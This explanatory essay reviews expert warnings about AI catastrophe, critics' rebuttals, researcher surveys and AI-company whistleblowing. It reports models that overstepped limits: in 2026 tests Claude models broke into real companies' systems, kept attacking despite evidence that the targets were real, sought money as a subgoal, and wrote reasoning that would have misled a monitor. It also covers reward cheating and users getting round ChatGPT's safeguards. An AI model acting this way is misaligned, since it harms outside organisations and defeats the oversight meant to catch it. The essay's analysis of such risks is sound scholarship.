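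A person's knowledge is stored in the connections of one particular brain, and no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Engineers make digital computers precisely enough to run exactly the same model on different machines, though this takes a lot of energy. If one machine fails, the trained model can therefore still run on another.

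The next step is the shared learning that Hinton had described to the BBC, in which copies of a model average the changes from their training. Suppose one copy reads medical papers and another reads law. Training would strengthen a certain connection by 0.2 in the first copy and by 0.4 in the second. Both copies can instead strengthen it by the average, 0.3, and do the same for billions of other connections. Each copy then holds some of what both have read. Two people can't do this, because a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in the other.

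Hinton thought this was why a chatbot could learn thousands of times more than any one person. He added that digital computers can use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each connection contributed to an error. Nobody had found a method for brain-like hardware that worked as well at large scale.

The argument is strong up to this point, because companies already train large models this way. But the copies pool what they learn during training, and a chatbot in ordinary use doesn't usually change its connections as it talks. A model that has read more than any person also doesn't necessarily understand more of each page.

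Fast learning doesn't by itself imply danger. Hinton also expected someone to give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, meaning intermediate aims on the way to a goal. More control helps with almost any goal, so he thought a capable system would quickly start to seek it. In his view, if a superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it, so the most urgent research question was how to ensure that it never wants to. The point about copying helps explain why people might fail to stop such a system, but it isn't a reason to think that one would try to take control.

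### Bengio's argument, premise by premise

In a blog post, Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument has two hypotheses and three claims.

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. Anyone who denies this, he wrote, must believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on the material it runs on.
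2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. Like Hinton, he pointed to copying and pooled experience, and he added that AI systems can read the whole internet. He conceded that evolution has given brains useful built-in tricks that AI still lacks.
3. People could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own. Researchers already know how to train less capable systems to pursue goals, by rewarding them for success.
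4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. Someone might ask it to fix climate change, and it might design a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions did not make clear what counts as harm.
5. Once people know how to build superintelligence, somebody could therefore build a potentially rogue one, because alignment is difficult and one can clearly fail to achieve it.

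Bengio himself raised the objection that possible harm may never happen. He replied that nobody yet knew how to align such systems well enough, and that even a slight misalignment could do great damage if the system was much more powerful than people.

Bengio then described how this could happen. The simplest case needs only one genocidal person with the recipe and the equipment. Safeguards might not stop that person, since users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. A military system ordered to destroy an enemy's computers might treat people as obstacles. Another system might learn to get its reward by cheating, much as an addict gets pleasure from a drug without doing anything that pleasure evolved to encourage. It might then put that reward above every human instruction. Competition could also favour more autonomous systems, even if nobody set out to build a dangerous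 one. Bengio compared the problem to the one society has with corporations. Society wants useful goods from them and tells them to make profits within the law, but some pollute, and some lobby to change the law.

This argument makes a fairly good case that disaster is possible. Someone who accepts the two hypotheses has little room to reject the rest, and the fourth step is true almost by definition. But the argument doesn't give a probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, acknowledges that opinions on the probability vary. It argues instead that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it could end in extinction.

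The five steps also leave out the defenders. By the time anyone could build a rogue superintelligence, other people would probably have very capable AI too, and Bengio needs to explain why theirs would fail to stop it. Bengio and colleagues later gave part of the explanation, which is that people must learn to make AI safe before they can rely on more powerful AI to defend them. Some AI researchers reject the extinction scenario altogether.

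### From faulty training to lost control

The paper in *Science* describes a more practical route to the same danger. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, which usually falls short of what they want, so the system may learn to satisfy the measure instead. They also can't show it every situation it will meet. Either problem may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances. A capable enough system might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to other computers and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs banks or armies. It might not need to do any of this, because companies and governments could give it authority in order to keep up with their rivals.

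Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted developers to be required to show that their plans kept risks acceptable, and governments to be ready to halt development if a system showed worrying abilities.

### The break-ins of 2026

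Part of this route appeared in practice in 2026. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave the models access.

In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 spread malicious software through a public code library and then got into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the test with stronger hints that the targets were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly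 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

Other organisations had similar cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic noted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

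Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning had often called the internet a simulation. By September the company had revised this view, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on models' stated beliefs. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and for persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

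This supports the first half of the 2023 argument. Nobody wanted the models to attack those organisations. The models had a narrow goal, encountered a situation that Anthropic had never tested, and did harm while pursuing that goal, much as Bengio and colleagues had described. Mythos 5 tried to obtain money for something it needed to reach its goal, a small example of the subgoals that worried Hinton. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that the problem was this severe. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning would have misled it too.

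The incidents don't support the extinction claim. To cause extinction, a system would have to keep pursuing aims that people did not intend, defeat attempts to correct it and be powerful enough to win. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned exercises, tried to escape oversight or cooperated with each other. The models were also doing hacking exercises without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released products have. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

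In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models, which is better but still high. Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, but METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate with wide access. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which is about as large a change as the evidence justifies.

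| Danger | 2023 claim | Evidence by late 2026 | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content and manipulation | Fakes will make truth hard to recognise, and AI will learn to manipulate people | More deepfake fraud and sexual images; a simulated influence campaign gave an inconclusive result | Whether AI can change many real people's beliefs without their noticing |
| Loss of jobs | AI could replace workers, including those in fulfilling jobs | AI writes most new code at Anthropic, which still needs its engineers | Whether replacing tasks will lead to lasting mass unemployment |
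| Biological weapons | In two to three years AI could fill in all the missing steps, without safeguards | Large gains on computer-based tasks; no clear gain in a 2025 laboratory trial; Anthropic says a 2026 model could help make a known weapon | Whether a determined attacker could succeed with a current model |
| Cyberattacks | AI will give more people the skills to attack | Anthropic reported an attack run mostly by AI; test scores have risen sharply | Whether attackers gain more than defenders, and whether AI could help cripple a country |
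| Autonomous weapons | Machines will decide to kill, and rogue AI could use them | Drones in Ukraine can finish some attacks without a radio link | Whether an AI system could take control of weapons |
| Concentration of power | A few actors could use AI to watch, manipulate and dominate others | Surveillance misuse, unequal access and company control over who gets some models | Whether AI makes rulers or companies harder to remove |
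| Loss of control | AI could pursue unintended goals, resist correction and cause extinction | Models broke into real systems while pursuing assigned tasks | Whether a system would keep aims of its own against human correction, and whether it could win |

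## How far do AI researchers agree with the warnings?

Some researchers with records as strong as Hinton's or Bengio's think the extinction warnings are mistaken. Their reasons differ, so a rebuttal of one may not apply to another.

### Yann LeCun

In October 2024, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat from AI was "complete B.S." He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they get, because they learn from text. A cat learns by watching and handling the world, which he thinks is why it has a working picture of physical reality and some ability to plan.

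He thinks people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals that competed for rank. In his view, intelligence alone doesn't produce that desire, and engineers don't have to build it into machines. He expects them to give future systems fixed objectives and guardrails, and to gradually make them safer, as they did with jet engines.

Later AI systems have weakened LeCun's argument about technology. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said a model trained on text would therefore never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". By the end of that year ChatGPT could answer such questions, and its successors do much better. LeCun may still be right that capable robots, or AI that matches people at everything, will need a different design, but a system can break into a company's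 computers without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

LeCun's point about motives is better, but it misses Bengio and Hinton's argument that control helps with almost any goal, which doesn't assume that machines would inherit a desire for status. During the 2026 break-ins, for example, Mythos 5 sought money only to complete an exercise. LeCun can reply that proper guardrails would have stopped it, and perhaps they would have. His position is then a forecast that engineers will learn to build such guardrails in time, which is as hard to check in advance as the warnings are.

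LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds "world models" that learn from video and other recordings of the physical world. His business depends on his being right about language models.

### Andrew Ng

Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and teaches at Stanford. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has also accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

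He did at least run an experiment, which he described in December 2023. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that people cause them. This is close to the climate example in Bengio's argument. GPT-4 never called the function, however he rephrased the request, and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign.

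That was fair evidence about GPT-4, which mostly answered questions in a chat window. In 2026, Anthropic tested newer models on longer tasks with real tools, and in the scenarios based on the break-ins, Mythos 5 was usually willing to do severe harm. Mythos 5 wasn't given the chance to start a nuclear war, but its behavior doesn't support Ng's conclusion that models don't do terrible things in pursuit of harmless goals. Two later models did better, which gives some support to his wider belief that ordinary engineering makes AI safer over time.

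Ng still thinks people expect too much of AI too soon. In January 2026 he proposed a stricter version of the Turing test, in which a judge gives a machine several days of ordinary computer-based work and checks whether it does as well as a skilled professional.

### Melanie Mitchell

In June 2023 LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Most of the audience agreed that it does, both before and after the debate, though LeCun and Mitchell won over a few people.

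Mitchell's objection is more philosophical than LeCun's. In a 2019 essay in the New York Times, she questioned the idea of a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but so lacking in common sense that it would destroy people to fix the climate. In her view, intelligence is inseparable from goals, values and an understanding of other people, so engineers can't increase it while leaving everything else unchanged. If she is right, the fourth step of Bengio's argument describes something that could not exist.

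The usual reply is that understanding people's goals doesn't mean sharing them, as a confidence trickster may understand his victims very well. The break-ins also suggest that skill doesn't guarantee good judgment, because the models were expert at hacking but poor at judging whether to do it. Mitchell could answer that software with such bad judgment is hardly a superintelligence, and that people caught it. Both points hold for now. Her view is most useful as a warning against assuming that a machine with one superhuman skill has all the others.

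She still questions how researchers measure those skills. In December 2025, she argued at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, that they should test AI systems as psychologists test babies and animals, by varying the task and looking for simpler explanations of success. GPT-4's inflated bar exam result illustrates why.

### The authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics team, so they were insiders too. The four compared a language model to a parrot because, in their view, it stitches together word patterns without any reference to meaning. They warned about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices that a model picks up from the internet, and people's habit of assuming that fluent text has a mind behind it.

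Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter two days after it became news. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and left out harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to document their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. They argued that talk of a machine that might escape makes its maker seem less responsible for it.

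This is partly a testable claim about attention. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed some of their 10,800 participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. The headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about bias, misinformation or jobs, and immediate harms remained the greater worry. So the two concerns don't seem to compete for the public's attention. They might still compete among legislators, who have limited time, or among charities that fund research, but the experiments didn't cover either group.

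By 2026, comparing language models to parrots had become a poor guide to what they could do, whatever one thinks about whether they understand meaning. The complaints in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about data, energy and misplaced trust don't depend on that comparison. Two of its authors have since focused on different concerns. Emily Bender co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against what she regards as hype. The same year, Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, co-wrote a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents because the risks to people grow as they hand over control, a position close to Bengio's own.

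### AI as normal technology

The most complete alternative to the warnings is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, through institutions that people control.

Their argument starts by distinguishing between inventing a better model, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Headlines treat these as one thing, but only the first happens at the speed of AI research. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks will be even slower, since mistakes there can kill people or lose money, and regulators oversee both.

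Narayanan and Kapoor then distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people are powerful because they have tools, laws and organisations, and that they will have AI as well. People can therefore keep control through the methods they already use to manage dangerous machinery and untrustworthy employees, such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, without anyone having to build a machine with perfect aims. They think more and more human work will consist of this kind of oversight. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope when something goes wrong.

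Slow adoption is a strong argument against sudden catastrophe, but one weakness is that the companies that build AI are also its fastest adopters. They don't face the committee reviews that slow adoption in hospitals. If AI comes to do most AI research, slow adoption in the rest of the economy will offer less protection. In interviews with 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

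The other weakness is that controls work only if people apply them. The 2026 break-ins followed from a wrong setting at a company that talks about safety more than most. But Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that ordinary security practice prevents exactly this kind of failure. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts similarly thought, in September 2026, that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Seeing whether such failures become rarer or more frequent as models improve would show which side is right, but a few months of incidents aren't enough to tell.

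Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their view, but they have said what would count against it. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agree with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both groups accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a truly general AI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology, so much of their dispute is about pace.

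### The AI Impacts surveys

A few famous experts can show that the field disagrees, but not how many researchers hold each view. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has tried to find out by surveying thousands of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

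A 2022 survey went to people who had published at two leading conferences the previous year, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. In October 2023 the same team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and 2,778, or 15%, replied. Every respondent answered two kinds of question about disaster.

One survey question asked AI researchers to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2023, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, so at least half the respondents gave it 5% or more. The average was 9%, because some respondents gave much higher figures.

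The other kind of question did not include that assumption. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covered an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second was limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third to the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

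In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That combination is rare in public debate, where people tend to express either hope or fear.

Grace's team presented survey respondents with Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, and 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. On average, researchers seem to think that the problem is real and that the public misunderstands it.

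### Can the 5% figure be trusted?

The survey measures AI researchers' opinions better than its critics allow, though less well than the headlines suggested. It does not reliably measure the danger itself.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some told respondents to assume machines will outdo people at everything, which not every researcher believes. He is right about the question on long-run outcomes, but the direct questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and respondents' risk estimates were about the same or higher.

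Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. One version did name a cause, loss of control, and it got the highest median estimate. But disasters caused by loss of control are only some of the disasters that AI might cause, so they can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Van Erven's complaint therefore has some merit, since the respondents apparently had no clear picture of what might happen.

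Wording affected answers about timing even more. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047. When asked about all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, they put the even chance at 2116.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys is easy to find. She adds that much of the money went on paying respondents $50 each so that people without strong opinions would answer too. The questions are public, so readers can judge the wording themselves rather than rely on her good faith.

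A harder problem is that worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, which would make the results exaggerate the field's worry. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, illustrated the possible effect with numbers in an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster were three times as likely to respond as others, only about 20% of the field would hold that view, rather than the 40% found in the survey.

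The median is more sensitive to who replied. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If those researchers were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about half, and any stronger bias would push the field's median below 5%.

Grace has a good answer to the objection that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions. Most important, she looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined to warn about AI, and their median estimate was also 5%.

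That check makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. It also raises a doubt of another kind, because it means that people who had barely considered the question gave the same figure as everyone else. They may have used 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The Forecasting Research Institute found in a separate study that members of the public gave estimates almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that anyone who really meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5. That's reasonable, but it doesn't show that the people who typed 5 would have defended it against 2 or 15. (Superforecasters, for comparison, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100.)

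Grace accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. But people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she argues that the survey at least shows this is false.

### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) argue that AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question. Asking for probabilities, they say, treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and left a blank space for the answer.

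The survey team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, between 2020 and early 2024. This group is wider than the AI Impacts sample because it includes scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and 4.3% gave usable replies. The 15% that AI Impacts reports also counts everyone who entered any answer, but 14% reached its last question. AI Impacts therefore persuaded between two and three times as large a share of people to finish as the UCL team, which did not pay participants.

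The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and none dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%. Only 9% of the researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. In first results quoted by Tech Brew (2025), O'Donovan's team said the range of opinion in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

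The 3.4% understates concern about the 2023 scenarios, because the team put closely related answers in separate categories. Another 4.0% named "alignment and control", including one person who worried about handing high-stakes decisions to AI without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests. A further 2.0% named superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% named safety in general, and 1.0% named people's loss of agency. The five categories total 12%, or somewhat less, since one answer could fall into several. Even on this broad count, loss of control is the chief worry of only a minority. Merging categories would also raise the totals for other worries, and about a quarter of the answers concerned some kind of bad or careless use.

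### Why 5% and 3% do not contradict each other

Journalists and campaigners have cited the two surveys against each other, and Karanam, one of the UCL researchers, encouraged this with an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The question her team asked can't support that conclusion.

Suppose 100 researchers all believe there is a 5% chance that AI will someday cause extinction. They are also all certain that fake videos will damage elections within a few years. If asked what worries them most, all 100 might say fake videos. A survey like UCL's would then show that none of them named existential risk, while a survey like AI Impacts' would show a median estimate of 5%, and both would be accurate.

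People who think a terrible event is unlikely, and don't know when it might happen, often worry more about something smaller and nearer. The AI Impacts respondents were similar to the UCL ones in this respect. When Grace's team showed them 11 possible dangers, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses.

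A typical AI researcher seems to think that extinction from AI is a real but fairly small possibility, and spends more time worrying about other things. It is wrong to say either that most researchers regard extinction as the greatest danger of AI or that most dismiss it. Whether a 5% chance of extinction ought to be their main concern depends on how one weighs a small chance of an enormous loss.

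### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

A much smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, suggests that experts disagree partly because some know more about AI risk than others. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would share subgoals such as self-preservation. Hinton and Bengio make this argument, and it is the standard reply to LeCun. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

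Some sceptics might worry if they read more about the danger. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. AI Impacts also found that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of disaster, and that result is ambiguous in the same way. Ignorance certainly doesn't explain why LeCun and Melanie Mitchell reject these arguments, which both have debated in public for years.

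The UCL answers suggest that researchers' views of the warnings also depend on whether they expect artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level AI. About half the respondents thought it inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of the others, who were five times as likely to worry about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought it unlikely that simply enlarging current AI systems would produce general intelligence. Researchers who think human-level AI is a long way off have less reason to fear losing control of it, even if they accept Bengio's logic.

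### Industry and university researchers

Surveys show only small differences in alarm between researchers who work inside companies and those who don't, which suggests that working at a company doesn't make people much more or less alarmed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers.

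The UCL team found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs, while hardly any named the environment. Similar shares of the two groups, 43% in industry and 47% in universities, would let companies train only on text and images whose creators have given permission, which is not the position of most AI companies.

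Neither survey separates out the people whose warnings have had the most attention. "Industry" covers any firm, from a frontier AI company to a supermarket that uses machine learning to predict sales. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Most respondents to both surveys probably used the most advanced models and read papers about them, but didn't train them. The surveys are good evidence about the AI research field, but they provide little evidence on whether frontier insiders know something the rest of the field doesn't.

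| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Subject of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | June to August 2022 | 738 (17% of those contacted) | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | The same | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 usable replies (4.3%) | The one thing that most worries you | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
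| Survey of 111 experts | Published 2025 | 111 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |

### Opinion since the surveys

All of these surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. The AI Impacts respondents answered in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 was released. AI Impacts published another survey, of about 1,580 researchers, in September 2026, but they had answered it in 2024. When they answered, none of the respondents to these surveys had seen an AI agent finish a day's programming alone or break into a real company by mistake.

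AI researchers are not necessarily more worried now. Faster progress between the 2022 and 2023 surveys seems to have convinced them that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous. In that time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the famous warnings came out, and researchers brought forward their date for human-level AI by 13 years. Yet the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

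Opinion may have changed since. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 international experts published in June 2026, found that participants gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk if companies and governments carried on as usual. These results sound far grimmer than the earlier ones partly because the bar for catastrophe was much lower. A loss of $100 billion counted, and a bad enough computer failure could cause that without threatening anyone's survival.

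Opinion about the speed of AI development may have moved further. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by September 2026 several executives had endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, and a person can be more optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it. A different mix of respondents could also explain part of the gap. But if the new figure holds up in other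 samples, the demand in the 2023 pause letter, which almost nobody at the leading companies would sign, has become a majority view among researchers.

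## What have AI company employees said since, and what did speaking cost them?

Most of the famous warnings of 2023 came from professors and chief executives. Since 2024, more have come from the people who train and test the models. These employees report to managers, are bound by confidentiality agreements and hold shares they can lose.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024 and gave his reasons in a series of posts. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also doubted that OpenAI was on course to be ready for machines smarter than people. A few days later Fortune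 reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its 20%.

According to TIME, Altman thanked Leike and said the company was committed to doing more. That August he promised at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This promise was looser because ordinary product safety, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, could count towards it. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of his posts and continued much the same research there.

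Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

Besides those forecasts, Kokotajlo made a claim that could be checked. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared. This suggests that he was a careful witness, though it doesn't make his 70% forecast any more accurate.

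Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, lost his job that April. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and that the company later cited the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns led to his departure, and accused him of leaking a document he had shared with outside researchers. People outside the company can't determine which account is right.

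### The papers that departing staff had to sign

Kokotajlo's exit drew attention to the release OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and a promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, a stake in the company that "vests" (becomes the employee's own) in stages. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested.

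OpenAI had a second source of pressure. Its shares were not publicly traded, so staff could usually cash them in only at sales the company arranged. Documents Piper published showed that OpenAI claimed the power to exclude people from those sales, which meant a former employee might keep their equity but be unable to sell it.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision, although Piper found his signature on company documents that contained it. Within days OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. The exceptions were those to whom it had made the same promise.

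Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He told Roose that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. OpenAI then promised not to cancel any former employee's vested equity, so reports that he "gave up" the money slightly overstate what happened, but he took the risk before OpenAI made that promise. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because he wouldn't sign.

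In July 2024 several people complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company. Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on those promises, and it told people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

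These agreements complicate any count of warnings, because a former OpenAI employee who said nothing before May 2024 might have had no worries, or might have kept quiet about them for financial reasons.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier AI company. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

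The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
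3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let employees decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that people should not publish secrets while another channel worked. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

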